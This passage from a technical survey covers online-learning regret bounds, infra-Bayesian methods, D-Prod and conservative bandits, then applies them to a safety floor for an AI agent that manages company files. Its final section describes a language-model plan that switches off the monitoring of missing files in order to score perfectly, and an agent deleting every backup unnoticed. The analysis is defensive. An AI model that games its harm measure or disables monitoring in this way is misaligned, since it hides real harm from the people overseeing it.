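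Suppose one option pays the next binary digit of π after the point, and the other always pays 0.6. Hypothesis 1, "Digit", recommends the first option and promises 0.9. Hypothesis 2, "Sure", recommends the second and promises 0.6.

| Period | Bid, Digit | Bid, Sure | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Digit, by tie-break | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | Digit | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Digit | 1 |
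| 4 | 0.90 | 0.46 | Digit | 0 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.52 | Digit | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.57 | Sure | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.60 | Sure | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.60 | Sure | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.60 | Digit | 0 |

Digit wins at first because it has the larger allowance, but it soon uses up its balance by failing to deliver what it promises. By period 9 it has saved enough for another test, which it fails. If the digits behave like coin tosses, Digit loses at least 0.1 per test on average once it has to outbid 0.6. Its allowance over 10,000 periods totals 9.8, which is enough for about a hundred tests.

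The allowance also limits overestimation. A bid is never larger than the balance, so no account goes below zero, and the hypotheses together can't lose more than they received. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the agent's total overestimation over 10,000 periods is at most about 16.

### What the agent learns in the limit

Suppose that in each period some option guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent's hypotheses can identify that option and calculate the guaranteed amount. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudo-random lotteries, such as bets on remote digits of π. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit. For an agent with too little computing power to do so, they call a sequence of payoffs random if no method within the agent's computing limit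 can pick out periods in advance whose average payoff differs from the stated mean. The agent learns to earn at least that mean, so it stops paying more than 0.5 for a bet on a digit it can't predict.

The auction needs more computing time per period than the hypotheses do, but only slightly more. If it had the same amount, one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would then keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

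The criterion doesn't use the rewards that untaken options would have earned, which matters when the environment predicts the agent. Suppose the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 earns 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 earns p/4 more than option 1. Always taking option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking option 2 earns 0.25 with no regret. Minimising ordinary regret therefore leads to the lowest possible reward. Policy regret, which includes the environment's reaction, is lower for always taking option 1.

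Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas agents that minimise ordinary regret end up defecting. But the theorem only shows that some pairs learn to cooperate. In the proof, each agent tests tempting hypotheses only in rounds when the other player gives the most damaging reply. Other pairs could settle on almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee on its own.

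All these results concern long-run averages starting from the first period, and the agent considers only the current period's reward. An agent that meets the criterion also cannot have a low error bound starting from every day, for the same reason that no single bandit algorithm suits every discount factor. To average 0.6 in the example with Digit and Sure, the agent must try the digit option less and less often, so it could eventually miss an improvement in that option for longer than a discounting agent's horizon. In the auction, a hypothesis that loses its whole balance in a test after ten years needs another eight years to save up a bid of 0.6.

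New hypotheses can also wait a very long time. If the tenth hypothesis on the list always delivers 0.7, its allowance first exceeds Sure's bid of 0.6 around period 6 × 10²⁵. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) also satisfies the conditions and cuts the wait to under 1,000 periods, but it raises the limit on overestimation over 10,000 periods from 16 to about 330.

### Models that leave part of the environment open

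Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, starts with models of the environment instead of with rules. Each model assigns every action a set of probability distributions over what may happen. Any distribution in the set may apply, and which one applies can change every day in response to the agent's past. A model's value is the highest expected reward that an action can guarantee under the worst distribution in its set.

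Suppose the retailer's model is only that at least 5 customers come every day. Stocking 5 units guarantees a reward of 0.7, while stocking 10 guarantees only 0.5, so the model's value is 0.7. She doesn't have to assume anything about whether demand follows a pattern or whether customers watch what she does.

Averaging over the distributions in the set is an alternative to considering the worst one. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy objects that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees hold only for environments that match the prior.

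Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret against a model as

T × (value of the model) − (expected total reward over T periods),

taken in the worst environment that is consistent with the model. Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them must earn nearly the highest of their values. If 10 customers come every day, the model "at least 10 customers" is also true. Its value is 1, so the agent must learn to earn nearly 1.

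This is often an easier target than the best baseline. If 5 customers come on half the days and 10 on the rest, "at least 5" may be the best true model on the agent's list, with a value of 0.7. Always stocking 10 would average 0.75. Appel and Kosoy chose the easier target because, when the situation changes within an episode, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

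The retailer doesn't need this theory if it has a short list of actions and its days don't affect one another. Each action earns at least its guaranteed value on average, so the best action earns at least the value of any true model. An agent that earns nearly as much as the best action therefore has low regret against every true model, even if it wasn't given any of those models. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that EXP3 is sufficient in this case. Fixed share on estimated losses gives a stronger guarantee, because its error bound of 7.6% holds from any morning onward. Infra-Bayesian methods become useful when there are too many actions to list or when events within an episode depend on one another.

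### Rates and computing time

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced this kind of regret for bandit problems. For models defined by linear constraints, it gave a regret bound of order √T that grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe a model. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound so that it grows linearly with that number.

The algorithm runs a prediction market. Each candidate model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits if the market's reward forecasts are too high. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep profiting, and the market's total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The agent then chooses actions that either have low regret or help distinguish the remaining models.

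Appel and Kosoy also cover episodes of H steps with S possible states and A actions, where each model allows a set of possible transitions. If the total reward per episode is scaled to at most 1, regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), leaving out logarithms. For a shop with weekly episodes, ten stock levels and two actions, average regret per episode falls below 10% of the maximum reward after about ten million weeks, ignoring constants.

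Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which an agent can achieve regret of order √T in polynomial time. In this case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each model consists of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The agent repeats an action until the average outcome differs too much from what it has learned, then updates its knowledge and chooses again. The number of updates grows only with log T.

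Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. For example, if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes), even an agent that knows the true model can't efficiently find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy once the model is known, but learning is still hard.

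### Experiments with two arms

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It handles problems where one choice doesn't change the next. In one test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 and keeps its regret to at most 0.3 per pull. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per pull.

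This is a weak test of the theory, because a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent never learns, and would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 gave rewards of 0.7 and arm 2 gave 0.4 for years. Aryal and colleagues defend this, arguing that an opponent could be making arm 1 look attractive. But fixed share would move to arm 1, and if arm 1's rewards then collapsed, fixed share would still fall short of what arm 2 guarantees by no more than its error bound.

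The agent has a clearer advantage when one mistake can lose a very large amount of reward. In a second test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the arm that looks better occasionally gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm is which in the usual Bayesian way, but it doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The table shows median total regret for agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value.

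| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, correct prior | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second row shows the downside of this caution, a regret of 39.6 from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The benefit also depends on a model that includes the danger. No general method for a fixed list of policies offers comparable protection here, because rewards span a range of about 1,000, and even an error bound of 7.6% of that range is 76 per pull.

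Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of periods, so these results don't demonstrate the √T rates of the theory.

### When the environment is kinder than the worst case

The LessWrong post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines what low regret against a set of models implies in an environment that none of them fully describes. It predates Appel and Kosoy's bounds, but its argument is about the definition of regret, which they kept.

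Incomplete models do help in one of its examples. Each day the agent observes 0 or 1. Every 1 adds 10 to its loss, and it can also take a pointless action that adds 1. The observation is 1 on days whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. An agent that considers only simple random processes can have low regret even if it takes the pointless action whenever it sees this pattern, because all of its models assign the pattern an extremely low probability.

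An infra-Bayesian agent can use the model "0 on every fourth and every ninth day, anything on the others". This model allows a 1 on 66.7% of days, and the pattern has a 1 on 60.8%. An adversarial environment that produced the pattern would lower the agent's daily loss from observations by about 0.6, but the pointless action would add 1. An agent with low regret against this model therefore can't have that flaw.

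The protection disappears when the agent receives much more reward than the worst case under any of its models. In the post's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, neither of which its models explain. It is now doing better than the worst case, so it could touch the stove again and still have no regret. Similarly, if a retailer with a guaranteed reward of 0.7 received an unexplained extra 0.1 every day, she could waste it all without violating her regret bound. If she were compared with a fixed list of policies, the extra 0.1 would also count towards every baseline's reward, so it would not give her anything to waste.

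The post's author concludes that the provable guarantees are fairly weak so far, though better than those of classical learning theory. A commenter argues that touching the stove is exploration, which every learner needs, and that a rich but tractable set of models probably exists. The author answers that the agent had already learned about the stove. The commenter agrees that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching it, but expects natural algorithms to do so only if some plausible model predicts a benefit. The commenter also proposes a stricter criterion, then withdraws it because two models can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. The objection to the guarantee therefore stands, though a particular algorithm may behave better than its guarantee requires.

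### Agents that consider every computable environment

The benchmark for universal Bayesian agents is the optimal policy for the true environment, which is more demanding than the benchmark in either approach. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised planner that isn't computable and can follow a poor policy forever under a bad prior.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present a different universal agent, AIQI. It predicts its own discounted future reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and explores at random at a fixed rate. They prove that, for any ε above 0, AIQI can be set up so that its expected future reward is, in the limit, within ε of the best attainable from its current history. They cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, achieves this for any ε below 1/4.

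Unlike most of the guarantees above, this one covers the future that follows the current history, discounted by a fixed factor. But it holds only after an unknown time, and an agent already in a trap can satisfy it. It also requires a "grain of truth", meaning the agent's class of predictors must include the correct one. Which predictor is correct depends on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee can meet this condition with a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, but their experiments used a computable approximation.

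| Approach | Compared with | Speed | Counted from | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, full feedback | Best baseline on the list | Error bound of 2.7% for the daily retailer | Every period | One number per baseline |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Hypotheses that keep their promises | Limit only | First period | Slightly more than the hypotheses need |
| Appel and Kosoy | Highest value of a true model | √T in the cases studied | First period | No efficient method |
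| Kosoy and Pathak | Same, for one class of linear models | √T | First period | Polynomial time |
| Kim and Lee | Optimal policy from the current history | Limit only | Every period after an unknown date | Approximation only |

The retailer can use any plan she can compute as her third baseline, so she doesn't have to choose between a short list and a more ambitious plan. With full feedback and demand that doesn't react to what she does, her error bound stays at about 2.7%.

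## Protecting one trusted baseline more strongly than the others

The error bounds so far treat all baselines alike. Often one matters more than the rest, for example because it is a rule a shop has used safely for years. If the retailer wants that rule's performance as a safety floor, she may accept a larger shortfall against her other rules in return for a very small one against the trusted rule.

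### Why a large starting weight is not enough

The obvious method is to run exponential weights and give the trusted policy most of the weight at the start. If baseline i starts with a share μ(i) of the weight, the proof of the whole-run bound limits the regret against it to

ln(1/μ(i))/η + ηT/8.

Suppose the retailer chooses among a trusted policy and ten others for T = 10,000 days, with a learning rate of η = 0.03. She gives the trusted policy a starting weight of 0.97 and each of the others 0.003. The first term is then only 1.02 for the trusted policy, but the second is 37.5 for every policy because it doesn't depend on the starting weight.

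The second term reflects a real loss. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1 and the ten other policies always earn the same as one another. They beat the trusted policy for 116 days, the two sides alternate wins for 9,768 days, and the trusted policy wins the last 116, so each side earns 5,000. The first 116 days cancel the trusted policy's large starting weight, leaving the two sides with about equal weight. While the wins alternate, the agent slightly favours the previous day's winner, which then loses. The agent therefore earns 0.0075 less than the trusted policy every two days and finishes about 37 units behind it.

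A lower learning rate doesn't solve the problem. At η = 0.0008 the second term falls to 1, but if the trusted policy still starts with a weight of 1 − η, the bound against the other policies exceeds the length of the run. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) proved that this conflict affects every rule whose weights depend only on the gap between two policies' total rewards. For any such rule, the product of its worst regret against the better policy and its worst regret against the average of the two is at least of order T.

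### D-Prod

Even-Dar and colleagues avoid the conflict with an algorithm called D-Prod, which compares every policy with the trusted one.

1. Start with a weight of 0.97 on the trusted policy and 0.003 on each of the ten others.
2. In each period, divide the weights by their sum and use the results as probabilities.
3. Leave the trusted policy's weight as it is. Multiply the weight of every other policy i by 1 + η(r(i) − r(0)), where r(i) is its reward in that period and r(0) is the trusted policy's.

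If a policy beats the trusted one by 1 on one day and loses to it by 1 on the next, D-Prod multiplies its weight by 1.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991, whereas exponential weights would leave it unchanged. D-Prod therefore drifts back towards the trusted policy when the policies are evenly matched. In the 10,000-day example, it finishes about 5 units ahead of the trusted policy instead of 37 behind.

Both of its bounds come from following W, the sum of the weights, which starts at 1. In each period W grows by a factor of 1 + η(m − r(0)), where m is the agent's expected reward. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, after T periods

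W ≤ e^(η(M − G(0))),

where M is the agent's expected total and G(0) is the trusted policy's total. But W always includes the trusted policy's fixed weight μ(0), so it can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms gives

G(0) − M ≤ ln(1/μ(0))/η.

With a weight of 0.97 and η = 0.03, this bound is 1.02. It doesn't depend on the number of periods, so from the first day to any later day, the agent's total is never more than 1.02 units behind the trusted policy's.

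For another policy i, W is also at least as large as that policy's weight. The inequality ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z², which holds for z above −1/2 and which *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) proves in the course of a similar derivation, turns its chain of multiplications into a sum:

G(i) − M ≤ ln(1/μ(i))/η + η × (sum of (r(i) − r(0))² over all periods).

The first term is 194. The second is at most 300, so the agent is at most about 494 behind any other policy. For steps this small, a sharper version of the inequality lowers this bound to about 347.

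Exponential weights with equal starting weights would give a bound of about 110 against all eleven policies. The retailer instead gets a bound of 1 against the policy she trusts and accepts bounds of a few hundred against the others. These larger bounds shrink if the policies earn similar amounts. If rewards never differ by more than 0.3, like those of her fixed-quantity and replenishment rules, a bound of 300 falls to 27.

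Constant regret against a trusted policy requires a somewhat weaker guarantee against the others. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order √T against the best policy also has regret of order √T against the average policy in some environments. D-Prod has constant regret against the trusted policy only because its regret against the others grows faster than √T by a logarithmic factor.

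### A trusted policy that learns

The trusted policy in D-Prod is a fixed mixture of the policies on the list. *Exploiting easy data in online optimization* (Sani, Neu and Lazaric, 2014) allows any strategy in its place, including one that learns. Its algorithm, (A,B)-Prod, combines a learning algorithm A with a benchmark B. B's weight stays fixed, and A's weight is multiplied by 1 + η times A's reward advantage over B.

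The agent then falls behind B by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 units. It falls behind A by at most 2√(C ln C), where C is an upper limit on B's total loss. For C = 10,000, this is about 607. A company could therefore use its existing system, including any updates, as B and the replacement it wants to try as A.

The stronger guarantee covers only the protected baseline. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) notes that if the unprotected algorithm performs better, the combination may still have regret of order √T. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance which policy to protect.

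The settings also depend on the length of the run, T. COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm from *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, doesn't require T as an input, but its regret against the trusted policy grows with the square of log T instead of staying constant.

### When the agent sees only its own rewards

D-Prod requires the agent to observe every policy's reward in every period. Under bandit feedback, where the agent observes only the reward of the action it takes, protecting one action can increase regret against the others far more. Lattimore (2015) proved in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that if an agent's regret against one of n actions never exceeds B, its regret against some other action can be of order nT/B.

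To detect that another action is better than the baseline by a small amount g, the agent needs about 1/g² trials. If that action is actually worse by g, those trials lose about 1/g in total. An agent that must lose no more than B to the baseline therefore has to ignore improvements smaller than about 1/B, and over T periods, missing an improvement of that size adds up to a loss of T/B. If B is constant, the regret against the other action grows in proportion to T, so the agent doesn't learn.

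*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can stay close to a trusted policy's performance and still learn to do better, if that policy takes every action with at least some positive probability ρ. The agent then learns about all the actions while following the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. An agent using the paper's algorithm has an expected loss of at most 1 unit compared with that policy, and can still win steadily against someone who plays rock too often.

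The algorithm adapts Phased Aggression, another method from Even-Dar and colleagues. It mixes the trusted policy with an ordinary learning algorithm whose regret is at most R.

1. Give the learner a weight of 1/R and the trusted policy the rest.
2. Wait until the trusted policy's estimated total in the current phase is 2R below the best action's.
3. Restart the learner and double its weight. Repeat until the learner has all the weight.

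In phase k, the learner's weight is 2^(k−1)/R, so the agent can lose at most 2^(k−1) to the trusted policy. A phase ends only when the trusted policy is 2R behind the best action. The learner is at most R behind that action, so it is at least R ahead of the trusted policy, and the agent has gained at least 2^(k−1) over the trusted policy. The gains from earlier phases add up to at least 2^(k−1) − 1, which covers all but 1 unit of what the agent can lose in phase k.

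Regret against the best action is of order √T/ρ, up to logarithms. The constants are large enough that, with two actions, ρ = 0.1 and a million periods, the agent could still lose about a third of the maximum reward under this bound. Müller and colleagues also show that the bound must grow as ρ shrinks. If the trusted policy never takes some action, their agent can exclude that action and learn among the rest, but then it can't discover that the excluded action was better.

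Late feedback weakens the test in step 2. If a shop learns only after a month how many goods customers return, it may go on selling a bad product for weeks, and its records understate the cost of the experiment. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls this a "hidden debt". Its algorithm adds a margin of order √D/ρ to the threshold, where D is the sum of all the delays, so that it waits for stronger evidence before increasing the learner's weight. Regret is then of order log D against the trusted policy and √T + √D against the best action, leaving out logarithms and the dependence on ρ.

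*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), a later paper by the same three authors, covers choices made up of several parts, such as a route made up of roads. The agent sees the loss on each road it uses. The trusted policy must sometimes use each road but need not use every route, so it can include far fewer routes than the network allows. Regret against the trusted policy grows only with log T, and the agent doesn't need to know T.

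### Floors that are a fraction of the trusted reward

A floor can also be a percentage of the baseline's reward. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue while it tries out new web pages. At every time t, its total reward so far must be at least 90% of what the default page would have earned.

The agent keeps a budget, which is its total reward minus 90% of the default's. Suppose the retailer's default is a trusted rule that earns 0.7 every day. Each day she follows it adds 0.07 to the budget, and a trial that earns nothing subtracts 0.63. Nine days of following the rule therefore offset one failed trial. Wu and colleagues' algorithm takes the action with the highest plausible reward if a pessimistic estimate of the budget stays above zero. Otherwise, it takes the default action.

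This is feasible because the permitted shortfall keeps growing. After 10,000 days, it is 10% of the trusted rule's total, or 700 units, compared with about 1 for D-Prod. If each action's average reward stays fixed, the floor adds regret of order n/(cμ), up to a logarithmic factor, where c is the permitted fraction and μ is the trusted rule's average reward. Wu and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better. If the other actions' rewards can change arbitrarily, their bound has (cμ)² in place of cμ. With c = 0.1 and μ = 0.7, this raises the factor multiplying n from about 14 to about 204.

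The performance floor is harder to define when actions affect later states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compares several definitions for Markov decision processes.

- Comparing the policies' long-run averages ignores what happens before a policy settles down, so the agent could do badly for a long time.
- Comparing actual rewards is too strict, because even the best policy can break the constraint through bad luck.
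- Averaging over everything the learning algorithm might have done is sensible, but the agent can't estimate it from a single run.

The chosen measure is the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the agent has actually used. With high probability, this total must at all times be at least a fixed fraction of what the trusted policy would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start. The comparison therefore accounts for how the environment would have reacted to the trusted policy.

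In this setting, returning to the trusted policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, for example if an experiment has driven customers away. Garcelon and colleagues therefore assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, which rules out traps. Under that assumption, their algorithm's regret is of order √T. They tested it on a stock-control problem in which the trusted policy earned an average reward of 0.565 per period and the best policy earned 0.603. The algorithm never broke the constraint, while the same learner without the constraint often broke it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 periods.

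The constraints differ in how often they apply. One algorithm in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) has to meet the floor only at certain checkpoints, and its budget can be negative in between. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least a given fraction of the trusted action's.

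| Method | What the agent observes | Largest shortfall against the trusted policy | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Prod | Every reward | About 1 unit | Totals since day 1 |
| (A,B)-Prod | Rewards of A and B | About 1.4 units | Totals since day 1 |
| Müller and colleagues | Its own reward | 1 unit, in expectation | Total over the run |
| *Prudent-Banker* | Its own reward, late | Order log D, in expectation | Total over the run |
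| *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* | Losses of the parts it chose | Order log T, in expectation | Totals since day 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Its own reward | A fixed fraction | Totals since day 1 |
| Garcelon and colleagues | Its own reward and the state | A fixed fraction | Expected totals since day 1 |
| *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* | Its own reward | A fixed fraction | Each round separately |

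### What happens after a good start

Every floor in the table except the last counts performance from the first day, so early gains can hide later losses, as they can under the whole-run bound.

Suppose D-Prod runs with the settings above, and for the first 1,000 days the ten other policies earn 1 and the trusted policy earns 0. After that, the trusted policy earns 1 and the others earn 0.

| Counted | D-Prod against the trusted policy |
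|---|---|
| Over days 1–1,000 | 881 ahead |
| From day 1,001 on | 857 behind |
| Over the whole run | 24 ahead |

By day 1,000 nearly all the weight is on the other policies, and the trusted policy needs about 856 winning days to regain half the weight. The floor of 1.02 units holds throughout. But at the start of day 1,001, with interest at 5% a year, the retailer's discounted future reward is less than she would get by returning to her trusted policy, and the shortfall is 11% of the range. If the first phase lasts ten years instead, the shortfall is 37%.

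A percentage floor has the same weakness. Suppose a new product earns 1 a day for 1,000 days while the trusted rule would have earned 0.7. The retailer's budget reaches 370. If the product then stops selling, she can earn nothing for 587 days before her total falls below 90% of the trusted rule's.

The floor that applies to each round separately prevents this, because the agent can't save up a budget. But it relies on the strong assumptions that the agent knows what the trusted action earns and that a fixed formula links every action to its average reward. If the rewards could change without warning, the agent couldn't know which untried actions would meet the floor.

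D-Prod's protection weakens as the trusted policy loses weight. Its proof shows that the shortfall against the trusted policy, counted from any later day, is at most ln(1/p)/η, where p is that policy's share of the weight on that day. This bound is 1.02 units when p is 0.97, 23 when p is one half and 154 when p is 1%. The bound has no upper limit, because some histories make p arbitrarily small.

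A better algorithm can't remove the conflict. Suppose an agent falls at most 1 unit behind the trusted policy over any span of days, whatever happened before. Each day, with probability 2/3, a second policy earns 1 and the trusted policy earns 0; otherwise the rewards are swapped.

1. In any two consecutive days, the trusted policy wins both with probability 1/9.
2. When it does, the agent loses as much as its weight on the second policy on those days. The two weights can therefore add up to at most 1, which leaves a total of at least 1 on the trusted policy.
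3. Every unit of weight on the trusted policy costs 1/3 on average compared with the second policy, because the agent chooses its weights before it knows who will win.

The agent therefore falls behind the second policy by at least 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27 of a unit every two days on average, or about 185 units over 10,000 days and 1,850 over 100,000. A larger constant makes the daily loss much smaller, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the run. An agent that learns to follow a better policy must risk losing more than any fixed number of units when that policy fails.

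With discounting, a constant number of units is more than the retailer needs. She can combine D-Prod with the sharing step of fixed share and direct most of the shared weight to the trusted policy. Suppose she has two policies and each day redistributes a share 1 − δ of the total weight, 90% of it to the trusted policy and 10% to the other. The trusted policy's weight then never falls below 0.9 × (1 − δ). The D-Prod argument, applied from any day on, gives an error bound against the trusted policy of

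(1 − δ) × ln(1/(0.9(1 − δ)))/η + ln(1/δ)/η.

This bound has no noise term. At η = 0.1, the daily retailer's bound is 1.4% against the rule she trusts and 7.0% against her other policy, while ordinary fixed share gives 2.7% against both. She can therefore nearly halve her maximum shortfall against the trusted rule, starting from any morning, if she accepts a bound more than twice as large against the other policy.

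## Using the guarantee as a safety floor for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by choosing its own actions, now usually with a language model. Suppose a company lets such an agent manage its file storage. Each day the agent follows either an old script, which has run for years without trouble, or a plan from a language model. The company wants the agent to be at least as safe as the script has been, whichever it follows.

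### From an error bound to a harm bound

Let h(t) be the harm on day t, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. Here it is the share of the company's files that nobody can open. If the reward is 1 − h(t), the agent's normalised future reward is 1 minus its normalised future harm, and the definition of the error bound becomes

H(t0) ≤ H_i(t0) + ε

for every baseline i and every day t0, where H(t0) is the agent's discounted average harm from that day on and H_i(t0) is the baseline's. With daily decisions, two baselines, full feedback and 5% annual interest, fixed share has an error bound of 2.7%. If the script would keep 0.1% of the files out of reach on average, the agent keeps at most 2.8% out of reach. The variant that favours one trusted baseline, built from D-Prod, lowers the permitted excess to 1.4%.

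A reward that measures only harm gives the agent no reason to do useful work. Suppose the company instead uses w × (1 − harm) + (1 − w) × usefulness, with usefulness also between 0 and 1. Write B for the agent's discounted average usefulness and B_0 and H_0 for the script's usefulness and harm. Rearranging the error bound gives

H ≤ H_0 + ε/w + ((1 − w)/w) × (B − B_0).

The guarantee now allows the agent to do more harm than the script if it is also more useful. With a gain in usefulness of 0.3, its harm can exceed the script's by 35 percentage points when w = 0.5 and by 6.3 points when w = 0.9. A company that wants a safety floor based on harm alone has to score harm separately and make sure that every policy on the list does useful work.

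### What an average permits

The averaging rule of Schlag and Zapechelnyuk has an error bound of 4.3% for daily decisions. The first k days have a total weight of 1 − δ^k, which reaches 0.043 at k ≈ 320. An agent that made every file unavailable for the first 320 days, then matched a harmless script from then on, would stay within the bound. Lower error bounds shorten this period, but not enough for a company to accept it.

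| Method | Error bound | Consecutive days of total loss it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | 4.3% | 320 |
| Fixed share | 2.7% | 200 |
| Fixed share, weighted towards the trusted baseline | 1.4% | 100 |
| Fixed share, agent sees only its own rewards | 7.6% | 580 |

The losses can also recur. An error bound of 4.3% permits a month of total loss every two years, indefinitely. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk open their article with the problem of assigning emergency patients to doctors, and a hospital would not consider losses on that scale safe.

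Fixed share does somewhat better than its error bound suggests. Its regret over any interval of L days is at most about 89 + 0.015L, so it can't suffer total loss relative to a harmless baseline for more than about 90 days in a row. Anyone who relies on a safety floor should therefore ask for a limit on regret over short stretches as well as the discounted limit.

To lower the error bound to 0.1% with two baselines and full feedback, the agent needs an average horizon of about nine million decisions, or seventeen years at one decision a minute.

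Averages are least suitable when harm is irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each period as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that period. The chance of surviving the whole run is then the product of the payoffs. An agent with a payoff of 0.99 in each of 10,000 periods has a high average, but its chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

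The same arithmetic applies to the file agent if h(t) is the chance that it permanently destroys the archive on day t. With a constant excess of 2.7% a day, the archive has a 6.5% chance of surviving a hundred days. To keep the total risk below 1% over twenty years, the daily excess must stay below 0.00014%, about 1/20,000 of the bound.

### Harm outside the measure

The guarantee covers whatever the company records as harm. If the company counts only files that nobody can open today, an agent can delete every backup without affecting its score.

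Small errors in measuring harm weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If recorded harm is always within m of true harm, the agent's true harm exceeds the baseline's by at most ε + 2m. For example, an error of up to 1 percentage point in either direction raises a margin of 2.7% to 4.7%.

Large errors can make the guarantee defeat its purpose, because it applies to every baseline on the list, not only the trusted one. Suppose the language model's plan switches off the monitoring that detects missing files. The plan then scores a perfect 1 every day, and the guarantee requires the agent to score nearly as well. If the plan beats the script by 0.5 a day, its lead reaches 89 units within six months, which is enough for fixed share to give it the largest weight even if it started from the lowest possible one. The company therefore has to check every policy on the list for ways to score well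 while doing the job badly, even if the list also includes a sound policy.

### States that the trusted policy never had to face

A safety record covers only the situations it comes from. Suppose the old script works in two-day cycles. On odd days it copies new files to a backup, and on even days it deletes the originals without checking that the copies exist. The language model's plan leaves all files alone. Each policy is safe if the agent always follows it, so each scores 1 every day and fixed share keeps choosing between them with equal probability.

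In each cycle, the agent has a one-in-four chance of following the plan on the odd day and the script on the even day. When this happens, it deletes files that nobody has copied. After ten cycles, the chance of at least one such loss is 94%. If the company scores each policy by simulating it from the start, the scores never show harm, and the agent keeps switching.

Comparing the agent with the value of switching to the script now would be accurate, but it would not restore the floor, because the script itself is dangerous on an even morning with no backup. The harm bound gives a fixed floor only if the trusted policy does little harm from every state the agent can reach. In this example, the company can meet that condition by letting the agent switch only at the start of a cycle. In general, someone has to test the trusted policy from states that other policies have produced.

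Traps are the extreme case, because no policy does well from inside them. The forecaster whose first guess decided all later weather was in a trap, and her error bound still held. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) objects to any measure that judges an agent only on the states it reaches, because an agent in a trap can then count as a success.

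### Asking a mentor

An agent cannot safely discover a trap by trying out actions, so Plaut and colleagues let it query a mentor at any step, who shows what they would do in the current state. The environment may contain traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and then act separately, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids accumulates regret at every later step.

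In a simple version with two actions, the agent does the following.

1. List policies that the mentor might be following, and give them equal weights.
2. In each state, draw a proposed action, using the weights as probabilities.
3. Find the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that same action. If it is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and add the state and the action to the record.
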